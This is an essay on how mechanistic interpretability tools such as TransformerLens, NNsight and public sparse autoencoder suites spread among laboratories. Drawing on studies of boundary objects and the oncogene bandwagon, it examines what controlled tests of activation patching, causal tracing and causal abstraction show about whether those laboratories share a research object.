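### Specimens and packages

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's concept of a boundary object (1989) describes a simpler kind of sharing. They studied a zoology museum in Berkeley. California amateurs collected specimens for it, and professionals in different fields used them in different ways. Galison says this differs from his own idea because the specimens came without rules for combining them and the collection never became a discipline. A released model checkpoint is a good candidate for a boundary object because groups with quite different questions can use it without agreeing on much beyond which checkpoint they are using.

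In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura reached a partly different conclusion, based on a case where shared tools did bring laboratories to study the same thing. She drew on interviews, documents and laboratory observation up to 1986. Before the mid-1970s, immunologists, endocrinologists, geneticists and others all studied cancer in their own ways, many of them at the level of cells or whole animals. A decade later, many of them were treating cancer as a disease of DNA.

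She attributes the change to a package of recombinant DNA technology and oncogene theory. Recombinant DNA technology was the set of techniques for cutting, joining and copying genes. Oncogene theory held that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes, and its supporters claimed it could unite earlier work on viruses, chemicals, radiation and heredity.

The techniques first had to become easy to use. Early on, separating lengths of DNA in a centrifuge took exceptional skill. Then manufacturers began to sell equipment for electrophoresis, which does the same job more simply, and experiments that depended on it multiplied. By 1982 laboratories could follow recipes in manuals and order enzymes by post. Oncogene researchers also gave away many probes, which are pieces of DNA used to find particular genes. One laboratory had a technician sending them out full-time before it handed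 the job to a national collection.

Funding for oncogene research then increased. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth \$5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth \$103.2 million in 1987. Those figures may exaggerate the growth, because the agency first used the category in 1983. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, which it had tracked for longer, also rose from \$16.3 million in 1977 to \$194.4 million in 1987.

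Laboratories that adopted the package changed their questions as well as their equipment. One senior scientist had been studying how radiation turns cultured cells cancerous. He sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the DNA techniques, so that they could test whether radiation altered the genes specified in the theory. Fujimura notes that the probes were based on specific hypotheses about which genes cause cancer. It would have been difficult to use them for long without taking those hypotheses seriously.

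Biologists in almost every field applied recombinant DNA techniques to their own long-standing questions, and this did not turn biology into the study of one thing. In cancer research the techniques arrived together with a theory about what to look for, and that theory seems to explain why the outcome there was different.

Sparse autoencoders resemble such a package more than activation patching does, because they build in an assumption about how models represent things. But to show that they have had the same effect, one would need to find laboratories that changed their questions after adopting them. A laboratory that had always wanted a list of a model's features and adopted autoencoders to make one faster would not be an example.

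Even when scientists do align their work, their commitment to the shared theory can be shallow. A graduate student told Fujimura that he had moved from immunology to oncogenes because his professor said the funding was there, and that he could always change later. Oncogene work also produced publishable results quickly, which suited young scientists who needed grants. By 1984, she says, people were joining the bandwagon mainly because it was a bandwagon. The number of scientists studying these genes was therefore poor evidence that the theory was right.

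### Four explanations and what they predict

Together with Hacking's arguments, these cases suggest four reasons why a tool might spread among laboratories.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared object | Independent tools agree, and findings survive a change of tool. | Two unlike microscopes show the same dense bodies in blood platelets. |
| A trading zone | Groups use the tool together in a stable way but take themselves to be studying different objects. | Rival theorists accept the same measurements of the electron's mass. |
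| Self-vindication | The tool succeeds on measures that grew up with it and fails on outside ones. | Weber's analysis finds gravitational waves but misses test pulses of known energy. |
| Cost and fashion | Use follows price, availability and funding. | A student takes up oncogenes because there is grant money for them. |

All four explanations are compatible with a long list of users, so the list does little to separate them. Stable joint use fits both a trading zone and a shared object, and telling these apart requires asking what the groups think they are studying and how they would recognise it elsewhere. Likewise, a tool that detects something real should do well on its own measures, and so should a self-vindicating one. The outside tests separate those two. Failing them could also mean that people adopted an easy-to-use tool before anyone had checked it, which is the fourth explanation.

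Price is easier to test separately. If users switch from an expensive tool to a free one, cost explains at least part of the switch. If the new tool also reproduces the old findings, the users may have been studying something real all along, even if they switched partly because of cost.

Several of these explanations can also be true of the same tool. A laboratory might release a suite of autoencoders free, so that it spreads quickly, after tuning it to do well on the laboratory's preferred measures. A group that wants to control models and a group that wants to understand them might then both use it, and some of the directions in it might still be ones the model computes with. Shared objects and trading zones exclude each other only when they are applied to the same groups and the same thing. For example, two laboratories can agree about which activation they are looking at but disagree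 about the features in it. A trading zone can also turn into a shared field, as it did for radar, so the explanation that best fits a tool's first users may not best fit its later ones.

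## The record of adoption: who released the tools and who uses them

Almost every tool in this field is free to download, including the libraries, the sparse autoencoders and the models they run on, and some projects also let researchers use their computers. What a long list of users shows therefore depends on what the tools do, who makes them and what the usage figures measure.

### Reading and overwriting activations

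A language model normally returns only its predictions. An interpretability library lets a researcher attach a small function, called a hook, to a chosen point inside the model. When the calculation reaches that point, the hook receives the activation $h$. It can save a copy or replace $h$ with a different vector $h'$, which the rest of the model then uses. If $g$ stands for all the later layers, replacing $h$ changes the output from $g(h)$ to $g(h')$.

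Activation patching and steering differ by about a line of code. In patching, $h'$ is an activation that a hook saved while the model processed another text. In steering, $h'$ is $h + \alpha\phi$, where $\alpha$ sets how far to move along the direction $\phi$.

Neel Nanda originally developed TransformerLens, the best-known of these libraries. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, credit it with letting researchers test ideas quickly and without much computing power. Until recently, it reimplemented each supported model in its own code, so that the same part had the same name in every model. Researchers could write an experiment for GPT-2 and run it on Llama with few changes. But programmers had to reimplement each new model design, and the copy might not match the original exactly.

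NNsight works directly on models from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, without changing the models' original code. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, who describe the tool in *NNsight and NDIF* (2025), also built it so that a researcher can write an intervention on a laptop and run it on a remote server. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides that server, which holds large models in memory for many researchers to share.

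Other libraries have narrower uses. Researchers specify an intervention, and pyvene applies it to the model. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders. nnterp adds a uniform set of names to NNsight, and Murano combines operations from several libraries in one experiment.

### Code and results that do not carry over

nnterp and Murano were built because sharing had turned out to be harder than it looked. The layers of GPT-2 on Hugging Face are at `model.transformer.h`, while those of Llama are at `model.model.layers`. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a choice between reimplemented models, which have consistent names but introduce numerical mismatches, and the original models, which are exact but have inconsistent names. The originals can also change without warning. After an update to Hugging Face's software, Llama and Qwen layers returned their activations directly instead of inside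 a container. Code that took the first item from the container could now take the first slice of the activations instead, without an error message. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments.

nnterp therefore runs some checks whenever it loads a model. It tests, for example, whether the activations have the expected shape and whether an intervention changes the output at all. Dumas calls them sanity checks and doesn't claim that they catch everything.

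TransformerLens has since stopped relying mainly on reimplementing models. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that wraps the Hugging Face models and supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Larson, the new maintainer, called the old design beautiful in theory, but said that any divergence from the original model could cause bugs and that support for new models lagged behind what people wanted to study.

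The new version also leaves a model's weights unchanged by default, whereas the old one adjusted them on loading. In GPT-2, each layer subtracts the average from an activation before using it, so $(3,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both become $(1,-1)$. Centring the weights, as the old version did, therefore kept the predictions the same but changed the activations, giving $(1,-1)$ where the original model has $(3,1)$. Two laboratories could both report using TransformerLens on GPT-2 and have different numbers for the same layer and text.

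Even when the software runs properly, repeating a study may only partly reproduce its results. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) used its own framework to repeat two published studies. One concerned how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original study traced this to particular attention heads, which are the separate units in a layer's attention step. Some, called name movers, copy the right name into the answer. Others, called S-inhibition heads, make the name movers less likely to copy the name that appears twice.

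Murano ranked the same three name movers as most important. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' influence on each one, the preference for "Mary" fell by 28.9% and 22.8% of the possible change for two of them and rose by 4.9% for the third.

The other study was about a direction in Llama 2 that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The effect of adding or subtracting it was within 0.03 of the original result, on a scale where 1 means closing the whole gap between the two kinds of statement. The accuracy of probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict from the activations whether a statement is true, differed by as much as 10.53 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their results with published figures and did not systematically vary the prompts or settings, so these differences can't be attributed to the software alone.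 Still, laboratories can use the same name for a published method while making different choices about how to apply it.

In August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, made a third attempt at standardisation. *Introducing: interp-engine*, by Neuronpedia's founder, Lin (2026), describes software with 34 standard points at which to read or change activations in any supported model. His team checked the software against other libraries on more than 50 models, found incorrect outputs in some of those libraries, and helped fix them. Having several libraries was useful here because running one library against itself would not have revealed those errors.

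However, the libraries are not fully independent. Murano loads its models with nnterp, which is built on NNsight, so a bug in NNsight could appear in all three.

### The public suites of sparse autoencoders

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $f$ and back again:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

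The function $\sigma$ sets most of the list to zero, and each nonzero entry contributes its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$. Researchers call the entries latents. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the number active at once is its $L_0$. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that people suppose the model has. So even the developers of this SAE suite don't ask users to accept that its dictionary lists the model's features.

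Suites also often include transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a layer's MLP step from its input. This lets researchers trace how one latent affects another.

| Suite | Released | Maker | Models | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, three sizes | Every layer of the two smaller models, three layers of the largest |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs |
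| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Ten Gemma 3 models | At least twelve SAEs for every layer, plus transcoders |
| Llama Scope 2 | April 2026 | OpenMOSS | Qwen3-1.7B | Includes dictionaries labelled 16k |
| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen Team | Seven Qwen models | 14 groups, covering every layer |

The details of the first Gemma Scope come from AlphaNeural's *Gemma Scope*, a copy of Google's description. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, with two widths for each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. Despite its name, Llama Scope 2 appears on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page, under a model from Alibaba.

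The sizes of these releases are hard to compare because developers count different things. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) counts all the SAEs trained with one setting across a model's layers as one group, so its 14 groups contain 544 SAEs. The team trained them only on the residual stream and presents them as tools for both developing and studying models. Gemma Scope 2 covers three places in each layer. For some layers, Google DeepMind also released SAEs that differ only in the random seed, so researchers can check how much of a dictionary depends on chance.

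Most of these suites are easier to use than to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several of them and notes that the makers of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope all used proprietary training data. Outside researchers studying whether the choice of text affected a Gemma Scope dictionary can therefore examine the dictionary but can't retrain it on the same text. The paper also introduces another suite for Qwen3, which uses public training data and instruction-tuned models.

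A laboratory's release of a tool isn't always a sign of commitment to it. Google DeepMind evidently went to great expense to supply its second suite because other people wanted it, even though it had stopped making such tools a research priority. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team says that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hopes the suite will be useful to others. The technical paper gives a "surge" of recent work with SAEs as the motive for the release.

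Many of the suites are available on Neuronpedia, which presents rival companies' work in the same format. In October 2026 the site listed releases from Google DeepMind, OpenMOSS, Alibaba, OpenAI, the start-up Goodfire and the research group EleutherAI, among others, and let users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. A user can look up a latent, see the texts that activate it most strongly, read a label for it and steer a model with it in a browser.

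The list makes the field look a little more crowded than it is. Neuronpedia describes itself and SAELens as the same organisation. One researcher, David Chanin, is listed on the site as the maker of five sets of SAEs, and he also works on SAELens and co-writes the site's newsletter. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, helps to fund Neuronpedia and has released several tools there. None of this is improper, and a small field depends on people like Chanin, but counting his five entries separately would overstate how many laboratories have taken up SAEs.

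### Have newer tools replaced SAEs?

Two newer tools moved to the top of Neuronpedia's front page in 2026. The first, in May, was Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) explains that it consists of two language models. One translates an activation into English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

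This produces a few paragraphs of prose, unlike an SAE, which produces a short list of latents. Its own weakness is that the text can be wrong. Lin and Chanin warn that these tools confabulate, and ask for better ways to evaluate them. The text could be wrong even when the reconstruction is good, because the two models could come to use a phrase as a code for a pattern that has little to do with the phrase's ordinary meaning.

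Anthropic followed with the Jacobian lens in July. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how a small change in each input affects each output. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version of the lens in October.

New SAEs continued to appear. The post that introduced natural language autoencoders also announced eight new sets of SAEs, and by October the site had SAEs for Gemma 4, Google's next family of models. Researchers also kept working on transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a way to let some layers use more latents than others, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are effectively neurons. Both papers cite Gemma Scope 2.

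Some people use natural language autoencoders, the newer tool, on SAEs. Lin and Chanin gave one the direction of an SAE latent and sometimes got a reasonable description of the texts that activate the latent. They present this as an informal experiment and say they don't know why it works when it does. A proper test of whether the two tools agree would also have to count the failures and compare the descriptions with ones for random directions.

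So the supply of SAEs kept growing while attention moved to other tools. Releases don't show whether people used SAEs less. A suite takes months to make, so new ones could keep appearing for some time after most researchers had lost interest, and old ones stay online for years. A fall in use would show up first in how often people run SAEs, but nobody publishes a count of that across laboratories.

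### What the usage figures count

The best figures are for NNsight. A copy of NDIF's home page from June 2026 lists more than 110 published papers that use NNsight or NDIF, over 1,200 Discord members and more than 850 GitHub stars. In August, *ndif-team repositories*, on the open-source project directory Good First Issue, listed 951 stars and 91 forks.

The papers are the most informative of these, because someone had to get a result to write one. But one laboratory can write ten of them, and a paper counts whether NNsight produced its main finding or one minor graph. Many people star a project to bookmark it and never install it. People fork a project to copy its code, either to modify it or just to keep it. Members of a chat group may be researchers, students or people who joined to ask one question.

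In May and June 2025, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) ran a European trial, described in *eDIF*, that offered researchers free access to a computing cluster running NNsight. They received 29 applications and chose 16 people from seven countries. By late June the cluster was getting more than 700 requests in a day, or about 44 per participant. One experiment that patches every layer in turn could easily make that many requests, so the daily total may reflect only one experiment per participant.

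The participants' two favourite techniques were activation patching and the logit lens, which turns an activation from the middle of a model into a prediction of the next word. The tutorials for the trial used the same software to study gender bias and what the organisers called protective instinct, so a newcomer would have learned from the start that the tool can be applied to quite different questions.

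There are fewer public figures on use of the SAE suites. The landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* shows no download count and only links to the SAEs, which are stored elsewhere. A download count would include repeat downloads by automatic scripts and miss everyone who used the SAEs through Neuronpedia. Citation counts are a flawed measure of support because they include critics. For example, a paper that cited Gemma Scope 2 to argue that most latents are worthless would still raise its count.

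Adding the figures together would give an even less accurate count of users. Someone who runs Murano also runs nnterp and NNsight, and may use SAELens to load an SAE she found on Neuronpedia. The total would count her five times for one experiment.

### Why people would use the tools either way

Researchers have good practical reasons, such as access to computing power, to use the same tools whether or not they are studying the same thing or agree on what a feature is. Heithoff and colleagues needed five graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each to run a model with 70 billion parameters, which is more than many university groups can spare. NDIF gives people without a graphics card free access to models of up to 671 billion parameters. Participants in the European trial often preferred NNsight to TransformerLens, and the main reasons they gave were that it ran remotely and fitted in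 with the software they already used.

Training a suite of SAEs is also expensive. McDougall and colleagues point out that it takes much more compute than finding a steering direction. For SAEs and transcoders that span several layers, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, so covering four layers takes about sixteen times as many as covering one. Google DeepMind releases its trained SAEs and transcoders for free, under a licence that allows almost any use. A student who wants to study SAEs could download these in an afternoon instead of spending most of a year's budget on training worse ones.

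Teaching reinforces the use of shared tools. NDIF runs workshops with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a course for people entering alignment research, would switch its exercises from the first Gemma Scope to the second, which is built for Gemma 3. Students will then learn on Gemma 3 and may well choose it for their own first projects.

Alignment researchers who don't study activations also share tools. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for running tests on models. Anthropic released Petri, which runs on Inspect and uses one AI model to question another and a third to judge the conversation. Both tools test a model's behavior, so laboratories can share them even if they disagree completely about what happens inside the model.

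Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 0.30 probability that laboratories share a research object, $O$. She thinks that wide adoption of a tool, $T$, has a probability of 0.9 if they do and 0.6 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, learning of the adoption should raise her probability to

$$P(O \mid T) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.9}{0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

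Now suppose that instead of hearing about adoption she learns that two laboratories with very different tools have independently picked out the same structure. Call this finding $F$, and say that it has a probability of 0.7 if they share an object and 0.2 if they don't. From the same starting point,

$$P(O \mid F) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.7}{0.30 \times 0.7 + 0.70 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.21}{0.35} = 0.60$$

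The finding changes her belief much more than the adoption does, even though the adoption was more likely if the laboratories do share an object. The size of the change depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if they share an object than if they don't, which is 3.5 for the finding and 1.5 for the adoption.

She may also have given adoption too much weight as evidence. If she puts the probability at 0.85 that free models, free computers and ready-made exercises would have spread the tool among people who share no object of study, her answer drops from 0.39 to 0.31, almost where she started.

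## Controlled tests of activation patching

People may use a tool because free computers and ready-made exercises are available, whether or not it works. Researchers have been testing activation patching in earnest since 2023. Their disputes are more revealing than a list of users, because people who argue over whether a result is an artefact have to explain what they thought they had found.

### The procedure and its score

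The standard experiment looks for the parts of a model that matter for the difference between two texts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, she gives the model the Eiffel Tower text and saves its activations.
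2. In the corrupted run, she gives it the Colosseum text and records the output.
3. In the patched run, she gives it the Colosseum text again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a particular MLP layer, with the one she saved.

She then repeats the third run for every other component she is interested in.

To score the result, she uses the model's logits, which are the numbers it computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Let $D$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The score is

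$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the score is $(2.5+1)/(4+1) = 0.70$.

Restoring this one activation moved the logit difference 70% of the way back to its clean value. This is a causal effect, since she changed nothing else. It doesn't mean that the component holds 70% of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, and the scores of different components need not add up to 1. The score also depends on whether it is calculated from logit differences or probabilities. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 0.98, 0.27 and 0.92 in the three runs, and the same patch would score 0.92 instead of 0.70.

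A high score also does not show that the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two components, A and B. Suppose the model needs both to give the right answer. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but copying a corrupted A into the clean run ruins it. If either component is enough by itself, copying in the clean A restores the answer, and copying in the corrupted A does not ruin it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

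A component can even get a perfect score just for passing on a result. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output fully restores the answer, because that output includes the head's contribution.

Finally, the score reflects only what differs between the two texts. If one text asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads, patching can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it won't find the ones that register that the answer should be a country.

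### One operation and four research objects

Several groups arrived at activation patching while looking for different things. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took it from the study of causes in fields such as medicine. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, the aspirin may also affect their recovery, so statisticians call it a mediator of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure one neuron's part in this change, they left "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man". Much of the effect ran through relatively few components.

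In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) looked for the variables of an algorithm inside a neural network. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first compute $x+y$ at a location $L_1$ and then add $z$. To test this hypothesis, a researcher runs the network on $(1,2,3)$ but replaces the activation at $L_1$ with the one from $(4,5,6)$. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be $4+5+3=12$. They call the swap an interchange intervention. If the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that preserves its causal structure. They used the method on a language model called BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that it partly matched an algorithm from logic.

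In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked where a large language model stores its facts. They corrupted the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", by adding random noise to its encoding. Across 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. They called the method causal tracing and concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

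In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", a study Murano later repeated. They wanted to find the whole circuit, meaning the part of the network responsible for this behaviour. They introduced path patching, which changes a component's effect on selected later components and leaves its other effects unchanged. Working backwards from the output, they assembled a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

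Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites all four groups together for the technique. This is reasonable as a description of the operation, since each group overwrites an activation and observes the output. But the groups make different claims, which different findings would refute. A component can mediate an effect without being a storage site. It can also belong to a circuit without representing any variable that a person would put in an algorithm.

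Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see a similar division across the field. Some researchers ask what a model represents and others ask what operations it performs, which the paper describes as "divergent goals and objects of study".

### How far the answer depends on the procedure

Zhang and Nanda complained that nearly every paper had its own way of corrupting the text and measuring the effect. They compared adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, with swapping in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak nearly disappeared with word swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

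They then tried to find the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit by patching one head at a time, over 500 prompts. When they measured the effect by probability, the two kinds of corruption picked out different heads:

| Kind of head | In the circuit | Found with word swaps | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the answer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
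| Duplicate-token heads, which detect the repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All of these heads belonged to the published circuit, so the results are more incomplete than contradictory. The choice of word to corrupt also mattered. These experiments corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead, almost every method found all three name movers.

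Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters on normal text. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a word swap they behave normally with the two names' roles reversed, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully repairs the answer after a word swap (a score of 1.04), but repairs only about half of it after noise (0.49). Still, Zhang and Nanda don't say that the results with noise are wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks the word swaps gave the sharper peaks.

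The choice of measure also changed the results. Meng and colleagues had emphasised the last token of the subject. With word swaps, the total effect there was 4.33 times as large as on the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise and logit differences, the total effect was larger on the middle tokens. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has cut the answer's probability to 0.03, such a component can lower it by at most 0.03.

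Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps and logit differences, and their caveats have reached people who only want to use the technique. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting information in computer code, cites them for the warning that results depend on the prompts, the corruption and the measure. This is partial agreement on a procedure, which researchers can share without agreeing on whether they are looking for mediators, variables or storage sites.

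### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their claim that facts are stored in the middle layers by building ROME, an editing method that alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME worked well in the middle layers, and they took this as support for their claim.

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J already completed correctly. At layer 6, the default layer for the editing method ROME in that model, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only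 to 94.8%.

One reason for the low correlation is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. This also weakens the original argument, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't confirm that the fact was stored in one place. Editing a layer can change the model's output even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

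Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where a model stores factual information. They also tested a form of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the correct answer even when noise is added to the subject. Tracing scores then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. "Where the fact is" seems to have meant both the layers where one can restore an answer and the layers where one can replace it, which need not be the same.

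### A perfect score from the wrong direction

The experiments so far have replaced whole components. Researchers who think that features are directions often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this kind of patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature, while working through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

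A toy case with three numbers shows how. It patches along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses in a counterexample of its own. Suppose that the activation is always $h = (x, 0, x)$, where $x$ is 1 for one kind of text and −1 for the other, and that the later layers compute

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

On ordinary texts the third number does all the work. The first number tracks $x$, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. The clean activation is $(1,0,1)$, which gives $y = 1$, and the corrupted one is $(-1,0,-1)$, which gives $y=-1$. Their parts along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so patching produces

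$$(-1,0,-1) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,1,-1), \qquad y = 2 - 1 = 1$$

The patch scores a perfect 1. The direction $v$ also tracks $x$ exactly, so an experimenter who looked only at when $v$ was active would think she had found the right feature. Yet patching either number alone would do nothing.

Makelov and colleagues look for the further evidence that a researcher would need before trusting patching along directions, rather than concluding that the method is useless. In a reply published in 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and they blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some force, because a direction in a real model will probably include some part that later layers ignore. Researchers therefore need a rule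 for how large that part can be before the explanation counts as an illusion, and they can't get that rule from measuring the output accurately.

### Explanations that pass the same tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit more thoroughly than most. When they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. But when they knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both still performed alike. Removing heads at random, or a whole class at a time, revealed no serious gap between the two. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found gaps of up to 87% of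 the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, built without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, reproduced the model's performance about as well as the full circuit. Random removals showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both.

Their explanation predicted something new. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. In Hacking's terms, they were using the circuit to find out something else. They admit, though, that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. The simpler circuit also predicts the same mistake, since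 it too works by detecting the repeated name.

Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem is general, and that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Geiger and colleagues' addition example shows how this could happen. A network could keep $x$, $y$ and $z$ separate through all its layers and add them in one step at the end. Swapping the numbers that carry $x$ and $y$ for those from a second input, $(x', y', z')$, would always give $x'+y'+z$, as predicted by an algorithm that starts with $x+y$. Swapping the numbers that carry $y$ and $z$ would always give $x+y'+z'$, as predicted by an algorithm that starts with $y+z$. The network would therefore pass every test for both algorithms, although it computes neither $x+y$ nor $y+z$.

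Both verdicts are defensible, because an abstraction is supposed to leave out detail, and each algorithm correctly describes what happens when someone intervenes on its variables. The algorithms conflict only if each is taken to give the order in which the network adds. The results are enough for a researcher who wants to predict the effects of interventions, but they don't show what the network computes step by step.

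The difficulty gets worse when a variable can be spread over many numbers, as in the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Researchers then need a map between activations and variables. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if any map is allowed, causal abstraction becomes trivial, because nearly any network can be made to match nearly any algorithm that gives the same answers. Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. For each swap, it finds the algorithm's answer and selects an activation from which the network produces that answer, so the network passes only because whoever compiled the table already knew the answers.

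The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A successful match is then much more informative, but the restriction is reasonable only if models represent variables as directions, which is disputed. Researchers can agree on how to patch a whole attention head while disagreeing about features, but agreeing on which maps to allow requires some position on what a feature is.

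### Recent standards

Papers from 2026 still disagree about how much a successful patch proves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls patching indispensable for moving from speculation to "rigorous causal proof". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* says, in effect, that an intervention can be causal without confirming an interpretation of the unmodified model. The tests support this more cautious view.

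*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a higher standard of evidence: researchers should claim a circuit only if patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For patching, these include that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the measure reflects the property of interest. The backup heads violate the first assumption, and the toy direction $v$ violates the second.

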